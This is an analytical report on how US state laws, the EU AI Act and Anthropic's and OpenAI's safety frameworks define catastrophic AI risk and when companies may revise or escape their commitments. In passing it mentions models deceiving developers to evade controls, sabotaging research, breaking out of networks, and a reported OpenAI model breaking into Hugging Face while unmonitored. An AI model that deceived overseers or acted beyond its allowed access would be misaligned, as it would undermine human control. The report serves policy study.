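A frontier model is a foundation model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer that uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and 2 × 10²⁵ to fine-tune it has passed the threshold. Most of the duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

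The California legislature adjusted these boundaries while it was considering the bill. An earlier draft, summarised by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, set the casualty figure at 100. The final figure of 50 covers more disasters, but other changes narrowed the bill. According to the committee, late amendments added the exclusions for public information, share values and federal activity, and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. The figure of 50 reflects a choice about how bad a disaster must be before the state treats it differently from an ordinary accident, rather than any fact about AI.

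### How California revises its definitions

California's Department of Technology must review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. It has to consider international and federal thresholds, consult companies and researchers, and favour definitions that are simple, that a developer can apply before training begins, and that outsiders can check. It then sends recommendations to the legislature, which does not have to adopt them.

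"Catastrophic risk" is not on the department's list of definitions to review, so the required review may change which companies the law covers but not which harms. If lawmakers decided that mass manipulation belonged beside weapons and cyberattacks, they would have to amend the statute, and no scheduled review would prompt them to do so. Inflation will also reduce the real value of the $1 billion figure. At 3 per cent a year, it would be worth about $740 million in today's money after ten years.

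The reason for this division is that the limit on computing power will go out of date quickly, whereas people's view of how many deaths make a catastrophe probably will not. But the statute fixes the casualty figure and the routes to harm in the same definition, and the routes are less stable. In its findings, the legislature did acknowledge one gap: models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may later pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

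Revision happens faster inside companies. SB 53 requires a large developer to have a framework that explains how it sets thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow the framework.

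The law makes some of a company's promises legally binding but lets the company rewrite them. The company must state a reason for the change, which critics can examine and quote back to it later. However, the law sets no standard for an adequate reason and gives no official the power to reject one.

### New York and Illinois

New York began with broader wording. The original bill for its RAISE Act, as published by the New York State Senate, required developers to set out "reasonable protections" that would "appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). On 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that aligned the act with California's law.

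The amended version, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word, with the same exclusions. So does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which the governor signed on 6 July 2026. The three laws differ mainly in how they enforce the definition and how officials can propose changes.

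| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to publish a framework begins | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Usual deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Largest civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
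| First official recommendations due | By January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 |
| What the recommendations cover | Three definitions of the models and developers covered | Any part of the law | Any part of the law |

A critical safety incident includes any harm that results from a catastrophic risk. It also includes theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model, if either leads to death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around its controls can count even if no one is injured, provided it shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during tests designed to provoke it does not count.

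Officials in New York and Illinois can recommend a new definition of catastrophic risk, which makes their reviews broader than California's. New York's financial regulator can also write rules under the act and consider additional reporting requirements. Its rules can fill in details, but the casualty figure and the three routes to harm are in the statute. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law*, a bill introduced in May 2026, would also have the regulator set minimum standards for companies' frameworks by July 2028.

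Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the shared wording as a de facto national standard. Lawmakers quoted by Capitol News Illinois (2026) estimate that the three states make up about 40 per cent of the US AI market. A common definition saves companies from running three sets of assessments, but it may discourage revision. A state that added a fourth route to harm would end the uniformity, and companies would probably object for that reason alone.

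### One attack under two laws

Suppose a criminal gang uses a model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train to attack a payroll company with customers in California and Germany. The attack destroys data worth $1.1 billion. Nobody is hurt. The model finds the flaws and writes the attack, while a gang member reads and approves each step.

The attack falls within the EU's definitions. The model was trained with well over 10²⁵ operations, and large cyberattacks are among the four risks that signatories of the Code must assess. The AI Act also defines serious harm to property as a serious incident, with no minimum loss, so the provider would probably have to report the attack.

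The cyberattack seems to fall outside California's definition, even though the loss exceeds $1 billion, because the attack involves none of the listed kinds of weapon, the model obeyed its user, and a person supervised it. The result would be the same in New York and Illinois, which use the same words.

Now suppose the gang member leaves and the model finishes the attack alone. The victims lose just as much, but the attack now meets California's definition. The developer would have 15 days to report it there and 72 hours in the other two states, once their laws apply. The distinction makes some sense if legislators wanted to leave human-directed crime to the criminal law and focus on machines acting alone. But the model carries out most of the attack in both cases, and its developer could have prevented both with the same safeguards.

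In a harder case between these two, the gang member approves 4,000 steps by clicking a button without reading any of them. A court would have to decide whether that is "meaningful" oversight. SB 53 directs courts to interpret the act liberally in light of its purposes, which favours treating the clicks as no oversight, much as Fuller's approach to the park rule would.

Small changes to the facts can also change which laws apply. If $200 million of the loss were a fall in the payroll company's share price, only $900 million would count, and even the unsupervised attack would fall outside California's definition. If the model had taken 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train, it would fall outside all three state laws but still be above the EU's threshold.

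### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish rules, such as a speed limit of 30 miles an hour, from standards, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care. The limit of 10²⁶ operations is a rule, and New York's original requirement of "reasonable protections" was a standard.

Rules give companies certainty. A developer can work out in advance whether training its model will take more than 10²⁶ operations, and a prosecutor does not have to prove that the company behaved unreasonably. Governor Hochul's objection to the first RAISE Act was essentially that companies could not tell what it required.

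The objection to rules is that they stay certain after they stop being useful. An efficient model that takes 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train may be more dangerous than an inefficient one that takes 1.1 × 10²⁶, yet only the second is a frontier model under the state laws. A precise rule can also be hard to enforce, because outsiders cannot count the operations in a private data centre. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Illinois's audits partly address this criticism, but the auditors will check whether a company follows its framework, not whether the framework's thresholds are sound.

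Standards last longer because they can apply to dangers that nobody had in mind when the legislature wrote them. "Systemic risk" could cover a harm first noticed in 2030 without any amendment. But a company may not learn what a standard required until a court or regulator rules on its conduct, after the harm. Some companies will overspend on compliance, and others will bet that officials won't act. A standard also gives power to whoever interprets it, and the people who know most about an AI model usually work for its developer.

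The economist and legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that rules cost more to write, while standards cost more to apply. Let F be the extra cost of writing a rule, n the number of decisions a year that it simplifies, s the saving on each decision, and T the number of years before the rule goes out of date. On cost alone, a rule is worth writing when

n × s × T > F.

Suppose a rule costs $10 million more to write than a standard but saves $200,000 on each of 20 decisions a year. It saves $20 million if it lasts five years, but only $8 million, less than the extra cost, if AI makes it obsolete after two. Speed limits are worth writing as rules because they guide millions of drivers and rarely need to change. Frontier AI has few developers and changes quickly, which favours standards. But standards become clearer as courts decide cases, and there may be few cases because there are so few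 developers.

The EU defines the danger with a general standard, uses a numerical rule to presume which models meet it, and lets officials correct the rule when it covers too many models or too few. This answers the main objection to standards and the main objection to rules, but it works only if the Commission has enough experts to judge a provider's evidence and to spot dangerous models below the numerical threshold. The US states instead specify how large a disaster must be and let developers choose the capability thresholds. This makes good use of what developers know, but it also lets them decide how demanding the law will be for their own models.

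### Companies with two sets of definitions

Legal definitions have led companies to keep parallel documents. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* uses "catastrophic risk" in what the company calls its plain meaning, covering the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. Anthropic addresses the definition in California's SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks. An attack that killed 60 people could be a catastrophe under that law but fall far short of what Anthropic means by the term in its policy. When Anthropic describes catastrophic risk as low, readers therefore need to know which meaning it is using.

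OpenAI says its *Preparedness Framework* may define catastrophic risk differently from the law and does not depend on legal limits on computing power. The *Frontier Governance Framework* merges California's catastrophic risks with the EU's systemic risks under one heading. It places crimes that a model commits on its own, such as murder and theft, under loss of control, although California lists them separately from evading control.

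Merging the definitions can introduce small differences. OpenAI mentions more than 50 "fatalities", whereas California's statute also counts serious injuries. An incident with 30 deaths and 40 serious injuries would meet California's figure but not OpenAI's. OpenAI presents its figure as one example of severe harm, so it could still treat the incident as systemic. The statute applies regardless of how OpenAI words its definition.

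SB 53 penalises a large developer for failing to comply with its own "frontier AI framework", and OpenAI has stated that its *Frontier Governance Framework* is that document. If OpenAI broke a promise found only in its voluntary *Preparedness Framework*, it would probably not violate this provision. The attorney general might still have a case if the promise had misled the public about how OpenAI manages catastrophic risk, or could argue that the *Frontier Governance Framework* incorporates parts of the *Preparedness Framework* by referring to it.

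The duty to justify changes also applies to the statutory framework. OpenAI promises to publish reasons for material changes to the *Frontier Governance Framework* within 30 days. Its legal department oversees updates, and important ones go to a board committee and to the board of its Irish subsidiary, which is responsible for EU compliance. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic removed nuclear and radiological weapons from its voluntary policy in February 2026, but the law did not require the company to explain the removal if the policy was not its statutory framework.

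Companies have a fair reason to keep their voluntary policies separate from the frameworks required by statute. If every sentence of a voluntary policy could lead to a penalty, lawyers would remove the most ambitious ones, and the public would learn less about what the company hopes to do. But journalists and customers mostly discuss the voluntary policies, and may assume they are legally enforceable. When Illinois's audits begin in 2028, the law will require auditors to check compliance with the statutory framework, but it will not require them to check compliance with the voluntary policy.

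## Caveats, exceptions and loopholes

Suppose a developer's safety framework commits it to testing every new model for hacking ability before release. A caveat is a stated limit on when or how a commitment applies, such as a note that the developer will use whatever testing tools it has at the time. An exception is a caveat that suspends the commitment in named circumstances, such as a national emergency. A gap is a case the drafters did not provide for, such as a model the developer uses internally but never releases. A loophole is a gap or exception that lets someone follow the wording of a commitment while defeating its purpose. The developer would be using the exception as a loophole if it declared an emergency in an ordinary year to avoid testing.

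Many caveats are harmless, and some exceptions have an obvious reason, like California's exclusion of information that is already public. A gap can also work as a loophole even if nobody planned it, so the drafters' intentions are a poor guide to how much a clause matters. It is more useful to ask four questions about it:

1. When does the clause apply?
2. Who decides that it applies?
3. Will outsiders learn that the company has used it?
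4. Can risk rise without anyone having to act?

If a company's obligations begin only when it releases a model, it can let an unreleased model become more dangerous for months without testing it, making a decision or announcing anything. A company that must announce any cut in its safeguards has to act before the risk rises.

### Competitor clauses

Several companies measure their own risk against that of competitors, which Stelling and colleagues warn could weaken standards across the industry. OpenAI's 2025 framework has a clause for the case in which a rival develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires in that area, on four conditions:

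- It judges that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer".
- It shares information "to validate this claim".

"This claim" seems to mean OpenAI's claim to be more protective than the rival. OpenAI does not clearly promise any evidence for its more important judgement, about overall risk. The comparison with the rival gives little protection if the rival is very careless, because OpenAI can then lower its safeguards a long way and still be the safer of the two. ailabwatch does not trust OpenAI to stay more protective but welcomes the clause, partly because it could make admitting that its safeguards are inadequate easier for the company.

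Anthropic was much stricter at first. In its 2023 policy, it refused to count other companies' language models as part of the baseline, arguing that a catastrophic risk from their models would not make the same risk acceptable from its own. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a forum post that compares the first two versions of the policy, quotes the only exception for competition. In "a situation of extreme emergency", Anthropic could imagine "a substantial loosening of these restrictions". Its example was a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, when AI could help to stop it. Anthropic would loosen the restrictions only after consulting governments, and would make its case public as far as possible.

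In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the emergency clause with a broader footnote. It applied if another developer were to "pass, or be on track to imminently pass" a threshold without equivalent protections, in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. That developer no longer had to be a bad actor. Anthropic reasoned that it would then add little to the danger itself, so "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". Anthropic also dropped the promise to consult governments first, and instead promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

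*Anthropic rewrote its RSP* accepts the idea behind the footnote but objects that the footnote confuses two situations. A company that stays behind the leaders can fairly say that it adds little risk, but a company trying to beat a more dangerous rival may have to add a lot of risk itself to reduce the total, so the amount it adds is the wrong test. The post also argues that the acknowledgement should have been more alarming, for example by estimating how many deaths a year the company expected to cause.

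Few readers seem to have noticed how much the footnote allowed. In the executive summary of its May 2025 policy, Anthropic still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate protections. Williams and Freund call the footnote an "escape clause" that made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle. They say many people nevertheless thought the pledge to pause was binding, and that Anthropic did not correct them.

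The 2026 policy reverses the direction of the clause. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards that it could lower if competitors were careless. It now starts from weaker ones, which it promises to strengthen in certain circumstances. Anthropic promises to delay when it has a clear lead. It will also delay as needed to match its competitors' safety if it has strong evidence that every competitor with "highly capable" models can show it has contained catastrophic risk. If one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it but "will not necessarily delay".

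| Clause | When it applies | Who decides | What outsiders learn | Can risk rise without anyone having to act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | A reckless bad actor is about to cause a global catastrophe | Anthropic, after consulting governments | The case for loosening, as far as possible | No, Anthropic must choose to loosen its rules |
| Anthropic, 2024 | A rival passes or will soon pass a threshold without equivalent protections | Anthropic | Anthropic's view of the overall risk | No, Anthropic must choose to lower its safeguards |
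| OpenAI, 2025 | A rival develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI | That OpenAI has made the change, with some evidence | No, OpenAI must choose to lower its safeguards |
| Anthropic, 2026 (promises to delay) | Anthropic has a clear lead, or all relevant rivals have strong safeguards | Anthropic | A comparison with competitors, if Anthropic partly relies on one to justify proceeding despite high industry-wide risk | Yes, Anthropic owes no delay until it has the evidence |

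Anthropic's 2026 promises to delay do not cover a close race with a careless rival, which is arguably the most dangerous situation. In such a race, Anthropic has no clear lead and not all of its competitors have strong safeguards, so neither promise applies. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the promises do not cover, but it does not commit to doing so.

Uncertainty also makes delay less likely under the competitor commitments, because Anthropic has to delay only if it has clear or strong evidence about other companies. It concedes that it will often lack enough information to know whether a commitment applies. By contrast, when Anthropic could not tell whether Claude Opus 4 needed stronger protections, it applied them. As an internal check, the policy requires both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve the risk report if a comparison with competitors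 plays a major role in a decision to proceed.

### Undefined qualifiers

OpenAI promises not to deploy a model with High capability until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. When it announced the 2025 framework, OpenAI advertised "stronger requirements" for what this phrase means. Under the framework, staff identify the ways the harm could happen, choose safeguards for each, and decide how to measure whether each safeguard works and what result counts as a pass. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's own leaders, then judges whether the safeguards together are sufficient.

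OpenAI has defined how it will judge whether risk has been sufficiently minimised, but not how much risk may remain. ailabwatch complains that this standard "doesn't really say anything", because it would be the right one for any dangerous capability.

An example shows how much depends on the missing number. Suppose a filter lets through one dangerous request in 1,000, and that attempts succeed or fail independently. If attackers make n attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

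1 − 0.999ⁿ.

If a filter stops 99.9 per cent of requests, the chance that at least one gets through is about 10 per cent after 100 attempts and about 95 per cent after 3,000. One tester could call the filter sufficient because it stops nearly all requests, while another could call it useless because a single success might be enough for an attack. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing the highest chance of success that it will accept. Under the framework, OpenAI commits to publishing information about its safeguards for major deployments, but it may summarise or redact this information.

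The word "sufficiently" may also let OpenAI avoid the competitor clause. The Safety Advisory Group considers rivals' models when it judges safeguards, so after a rival's release it could conclude that weaker safeguards are now sufficient. OpenAI may intend to apply the competitor clause whenever this happens, but the text does not say so, and the part on sufficiency does not require OpenAI to announce the change.

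Anthropic has defined the vague-sounding phrase "significantly redacted", which helps decide when outsiders must review a risk report. A report meets the definition if it omits information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important, so that a reader of the public version "could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with our conclusions". The company's Responsible Scaling Officer, its chief executive, the board or the Trust makes the judgement, and the wording suggests that any one of them can require the review. At least 200 employees also see the full report and can object. Only the company and the bodies that oversee it make the decision, but critics can check it against the definition.

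Companies rarely define how much risk they would tolerate. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve companies they assessed below 25 per cent on this. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. Stelling and colleagues allow that this vagueness may be pragmatic while so much about the technology is uncertain. California can fine a company for violating its own framework, but a violation is hard to prove if the company promised only to do what was appropriate.

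### Triggers tied to public release

A company may also promise safeguards that it owes only when it releases a model. For High capability, OpenAI's framework gives the following guidelines:

| Ability | While OpenAI develops or uses the model itself | Before external release |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Security controls | Safeguards against misuse |
| Cybersecurity | Security controls, and safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" | Safeguards against misuse |
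| AI self-improvement | Security controls | No further guideline |

The guidelines fit biological weapons reasonably well, because the main danger is that one of millions of unknown users will ask for help, whereas OpenAI knows its own staff. Anthropic used similar reasoning in May 2025, when it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that its ASL-3 security had to withstand. It argued that few employees could steal a model, and that an attacker was more likely to get help through a jailbreak, a way of tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions.

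The guidelines fit self-improvement poorly because a model that speeds up AI research does so mostly inside the company. High capability in this category triggers protection against theft, but no safeguard against the model sabotaging the research it helps with. ailabwatch tentatively wanted OpenAI to add such a safeguard. The cybersecurity guideline covers "large-scale" internal use, but OpenAI does not define the term, so it is unclear whether a team of 50 running thousands of agents would count. Since the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI has monitored its internal work more closely than the framework requires.

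In 2023, Anthropic listed its deployment measures as "Required for internal/external use", without distinguishing between the two. In October 2024, it began to allow lighter measures for internal use, combining access controls with monitoring. Models for general access still had to withstand intensive attempts to misuse them.

The 2026 policy relies more on disclosure. Anthropic's risk reports must cover an internal model if it could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those in earlier reports. At a minimum, this includes any model that does large-scale research without human involvement. Between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis of such a model within 30 days of determining that the risks are significantly greater, so the model could be in use for much longer than that before the public hears of it. Williams and Freund still consider this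 a meaningful advance, because no other leading company explains its decisions about internal models in such a structured way.

### Goals that read like commitments

Someone who read only the table in Anthropic's policy would expect more than the company has promised. A footnote describes the column headed "our plan as a company" as a summary of "commitments", and the column's entry for the AI research threshold uses the words "We will" to introduce security and monitoring projects. But some of the column's contents come from Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, and the policy's introduction says that the Roadmap's goals "are not hard commitments".

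The next column lists recommendations for the whole industry, with phrases such as "A frontier developer should make a strong argument". Anthropic is a frontier developer, so a reader could easily mistake these recommendations for promises that bind Anthropic.

The goals do well on disclosure, because Anthropic promises to publish whether it has met them and to try not to weaken them merely because it is failing. But they are poor protection against rising risk, because Anthropic doesn't have to delay a model until it has finished the work on a missed goal.

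OpenAI's framework also states an expectation that is easy to mistake for a promise. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that "we expect to further update" the framework before any model reached the Critical level. OpenAI therefore did not break a commitment when it began the rewrite only after announcing in August 2026 that it could not rule out that level in Astra.

### The affordance analysis

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, developed a more systematic way to separate a framework's promises from what it permits. They used affordance theory, which studies how objects make actions easier or harder for their users. For example, a speed bump discourages fast driving, while a locked gate refuses entry. In their version, an object can request, demand, encourage, discourage, refuse or allow an action. People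 can work around all of these except a demand or a refusal.

Coggins and colleagues classified what each main provision of OpenAI's framework does for three decision-makers: the chief executive (or someone he designates), the Safety Advisory Group, and the board's Safety and Security Committee. They also compared the framework with the 24 risk subcategories in MIT's repository. They concluded that it requests some evaluation in three subcategories, requests some research in another three, and only allows evaluation in the other 18.

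One analysis concluded that the framework does not guarantee any practice for reducing risk. It found that the framework requests, but does not require, evaluation of a small minority of AI risks. It also found that the framework encourages the release of models with "Medium" capability for severe harm and allows the chief executive to release even more dangerous models, especially if other developers do so.

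The finding about the chief executive has the best support. Under OpenAI's framework, he or his delegate makes all final decisions, "including accepting any residual risks". He appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group and can decide without the group. The board may reverse his decisions, but the framework never states when it must intervene. Coggins and colleagues add that he helps lead the board's safety committee. Their evidence is the 2024 announcement of the committee's first members, which doesn't show who sat on it when they published in September 2025.

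The finding about "Medium" models is weaker. The first version of the framework rated models Low, Medium, High or Critical, and OpenAI dropped Low and Medium in 2025 because they had not affected its decisions. thezvi regretted the change because the lower ratings helped people compare models, but noted that everyone had already agreed that releasing Medium models was acceptable. The Medium rating had never blocked a release, so it is a stretch to say that OpenAI encouraged such releases by removing it.

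Coggins and colleagues find that the framework demands nothing, partly because it is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". By that reasoning, no written policy could demand anything, so their method could not tell a strict policy from a lax one. They are also inconsistent, because they find that the same PDF refuses the Safety Advisory Group any power to block the chief executive. That refusal is effective because the chief executive has the power and a reason to enforce it. The framework can bind people he can overrule, but only with the board or a court behind it can it bind him.

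A court now has a larger role than it did when Coggins and colleagues wrote their paper, because California can penalise OpenAI for failing to follow its *Frontier Governance Framework*. They acknowledge that they did not study the effect of regulation. They also examined only one company's framework, so their results don't show whether OpenAI's is unusually permissive.

### The case for exceptions

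Companies can fairly answer much of this criticism by pointing out that a company may abandon a promise with no exceptions altogether if keeping it starts to seriously hurt the business. The public then loses the safeguard and any conditions that would have come with an exception, such as a public announcement. When an exception has strict conditions, people at least find out that the company has changed course.

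Anthropic's pledge to pause supports the argument less well than it seems to, because the pledge already had an exception, in the 2024 footnote, and Anthropic dropped the pledge anyway. Williams and Freund think dropping the pledge was better than invoking the footnote, which would have given Anthropic an incentive to argue that it was adding little risk even when it was adding a lot. They conclude that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that nobody will follow. This is a reason to write exceptions that a company can invoke honestly, and the 2024 footnote was probably not one of them.

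Fixing safeguards in advance can also be a mistake. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* at first criticised Anthropic for replacing specific security measures with general aims. After a discussion with readers, the author agreed that nobody yet knew which measures would matter most, so a promise to adopt particular ones would waste resources. The author still thought that a strong version of the flexible approach needed outside auditors. Without them, the company that benefits from the flexibility is also the only judge of how it is used.

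The other part of the reply is the marginal risk argument, that a safeguard adopted only by careful companies may not reduce total risk. This argument works for misuse when a criminal whom one company turns away can get the same help elsewhere, but not for a model that might sabotage its own developer's research, because a rival's carelessness doesn't make that model safer. A well-drafted competitor clause would therefore let a company relax its filters against misuse but not its controls on its own systems. OpenAI's condition about overall risk could have this effect if the company applied it carefully, but none of the clauses makes the distinction explicit.

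A strict commitment may also be useful even if it barely changes the immediate risk. Williams and Freund point out that a pause by Anthropic would have credibly signaled that it considered the danger serious, and might have prompted others to act. They doubt that a report admitting unacceptable risk would get the same reaction if the company that published it carried on regardless.

### One model under each clause

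Suppose a company has a model that could help a novice make a known biological weapon, which puts the model at OpenAI's High level. Four hundred of the company's researchers use the model, and the company has no plans to release it. A rival then publishes the weights of an equally capable model with no safeguards.

Under OpenAI's framework, the company needs strong security controls but no filters against misuse, because it isn't releasing the model. If a rival has released an equivalent model without safeguards, the competitor clause might allow the company to weaken its security controls. This would be fairly reasonable, since a terrorist has little reason to steal a model when an equivalent is free to download. The company would have to announce the change and remain more protective than its rival, but almost any security controls would meet that second condition. If the company instead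 treated the rival's model as part of the baseline when judging what is "sufficient", it might be able to make the same change without announcing it.

If the model's High-level ability were hacking, the rival's release would be a much weaker excuse. Large-scale internal use would require safeguards against misalignment, and the company's own agents would be just as able to break out of its network as they were before the release. The company could still avoid the requirement by deciding that use by 400 people is not "large-scale".

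Anthropic's policies would treat the biological model differently. The 2023 policy would not let the company loosen its safeguards, because an ordinary careless competitor is not an extreme emergency. The 2024 footnote would let the company lower them if it acknowledged the overall risk and pressed for regulation. The 2026 policy would require the company to maintain its ASL-3 protections whatever the rival did, so it is stricter than the 2024 policy in this case.

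If the model had also crossed the AI research threshold, the 2026 policy would not require the company to delay anything. The company has no lead because its rival has an equivalent model, and it has no strong competitor to match because the rival lacks safeguards. The company would still have its Roadmap goals, but it could miss them and continue.

The 2026 policy also has a disclosure gap. An internal model must appear in a risk report only if it poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. A model this capable would often meet that condition too. But if biological weapons were its only new danger, the company could use it indefinitely without mentioning it in a risk report.

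## Who may change a definition, and when

Most developers can rewrite their own commitments. They use this power to correct honest mistakes, but a company could also use it to escape a commitment without having to find a loophole. Some critics want definitions fixed before a company has a product to protect, while developers mostly want to revise them as they learn.

### The argument for fixing definitions in advance

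The case for fixed definitions runs roughly as follows:

1. A safety commitment matters most when keeping it has become expensive, because a company will take cheap precautions anyway.
2. By then the company has a strong motive to change the wording.
3. Changing the wording costs the company less than openly breaking its word.
4. A commitment therefore binds only if its author cannot rewrite it alone once it becomes expensive.

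Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company would lose 10 by keeping a promise, 30 by breaking it and losing trust, and 4 by rewriting it. The company will never break the promise, but it will rewrite it as soon as it would lose more than 4 by keeping it. A perfect record of compliance is therefore weak evidence that the promise restrained the company.

The best objection to the claim about expense is that a commitment can change what a company does before it becomes expensive to keep. Anthropic says it intended its policy as "an internal forcing function" that would make staff treat safeguards as launch requirements. Anthropic could have rewritten the policy at any time, but its engineers still built more accurate classifiers for blocking dangerous content to meet the policy's ASL-3 standard. The ASL-3 protections turned out to be affordable, however, so this success is little guide to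 what happens when safeguards are too expensive.

A company has a motive to change its definition of a danger when its models get close to that danger, because the safeguards then start to cost money. But that is also when the company learns most about the danger. Honest corrections and self-serving ones will therefore tend to come at the same time, and readers can't tell them apart by timing alone.

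A company can also lose trust by rewriting a definition. Williams and Freund report that some people lost trust in Anthropic's commitments after it rewrote its policy in February 2026. The loss depends on how many people notice, though, and a company may make a large change less noticeable by splitting it into several small ones.

Even if every premise holds, it follows only that someone other than the author must agree to any change in a definition, not that definitions must never change.

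### The argument for revising them

The opposing case starts from how little a drafter can know:

1. Definitions written before a capability exists are often wrong.
2. Keeping a wrong definition directs money and staff to the wrong problem.
3. The developer is usually the first to find out that a definition is wrong.
4. The developer should therefore be able to change it quickly.

Plenty of evidence shows that early definitions are often wrong. When Anthropic wrote its first policy in 2023, language models were essentially chat interfaces. They now browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks, and Anthropic has had to reword its AI research threshold repeatedly. The strongest objection is that the companies reporting these errors usually benefit from correcting them.

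Outsiders could partly test for this by counting how many corrections loosen a company's duties and how many tighten them. If early definitions were wrong at random, about half of the corrections should make them stricter, and the chance that at least nine out of ten would loosen the company's duties is 11 in 1,024, or about 1 per cent. Such a record wouldn't prove bad faith, because the company might have been overcautious from the start. But the company should then give readers evidence of that and explain why nearly all its mistakes were in the same direction. Companies clearly also make the opposite mistake of being too lax. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model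 could do.

The objection to the claim about wasted effort is that dropping a correct definition can expose the public to a catastrophe, which is worse than wasting a company's money on a definition that is too strict. Defenders of revision reply, fairly, that good security engineers are scarce. If 20 of them spend a year guarding against a minor danger, they are not working on a serious one.

Developers usually see the evidence first, but that is a better reason for them to publish it quickly than to change a definition alone. A company can usually show its findings to an outside reviewer in a few weeks. That delay would matter if a definition were dangerously loose, but much less if the company merely found the definition inconvenient.

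### Insiders, May 2025

Late changes are among the most criticised, and Anthropic made one in May 2025. Days before it launched Claude Opus 4 and first applied its ASL-3 protections, it narrowed the security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic said it did so because few employees could steal a model and a jailbreak was an easier way to get dangerous help.

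The comparison with jailbreaks is reasonable for a single dangerous question. It is weaker for theft, because a developer can repair a jailbreak but cannot recall a stolen model. A thief who has the weights can remove the model's refusals, run it without monitoring and pass copies to others.

The argument for revision also fits this amendment badly. Opus 4's abilities did not make employees less dangerous than they had been a month before. While building the protections, Anthropic may have learned how hard it is to guard weights against people who need them for their work. If so, it could have said how many employees the change affected and which controls had proved impractical. Without those facts, outsiders can't tell whether the original standard was unrealistic or Anthropic was about to miss a standard it could have met.

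Anthropic could have kept the old wording for Opus 4 and changed it for later models. If the company already met the old standard, it would have lost nothing by doing this. If it didn't, it would have had to delay the launch or admit that it had fallen short, a choice that advance commitments are meant to force.

### The pause commitment, February 2026

Anthropic gave much fuller reasons for its February 2026 rewrite, which removed the commitment to pause and the higher safety levels, ASL-4 and above, that the company had planned to require for future models.

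Anthropic blamed a combination of circumstances: ambiguous test results gave it a weak case for persuading others to act, governments had come to favour competitiveness over safety, and the higher levels required protections that one company probably could not achieve alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which describes its most demanding security standard, SL5, as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community. Anthropic says it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

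Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledged that its biggest change was the move away from the implied commitment to pause. Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, report that he stressed how much work the ASL-3 protections had taken and thought sufficient regulation was unlikely. Anthropic also justified the change by saying that the old policy had discouraged it from declaring that a threshold had been crossed.

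Williams and Freund reacted negatively at first but later cautiously approved. They preferred that Anthropic drop the commitment openly rather than invoke the exception for careless competitors. Anthropic could also have kept its word and paused, but it believed this would have left it unable to do safety research. Williams and Freund had already thought a pause unlikely, so losing the commitment concerned them less.

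Other critics argue that the old commitment was stronger than Anthropic now suggests. Williams and Freund worry that other developers, who modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, may now weaken them without adding any disclosure. They also argue that if the real obstacle is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should push harder for regulation than it has. And they think it could have kept more promises that don't depend on rivals, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or a board vote before it releases models above a certain capability.

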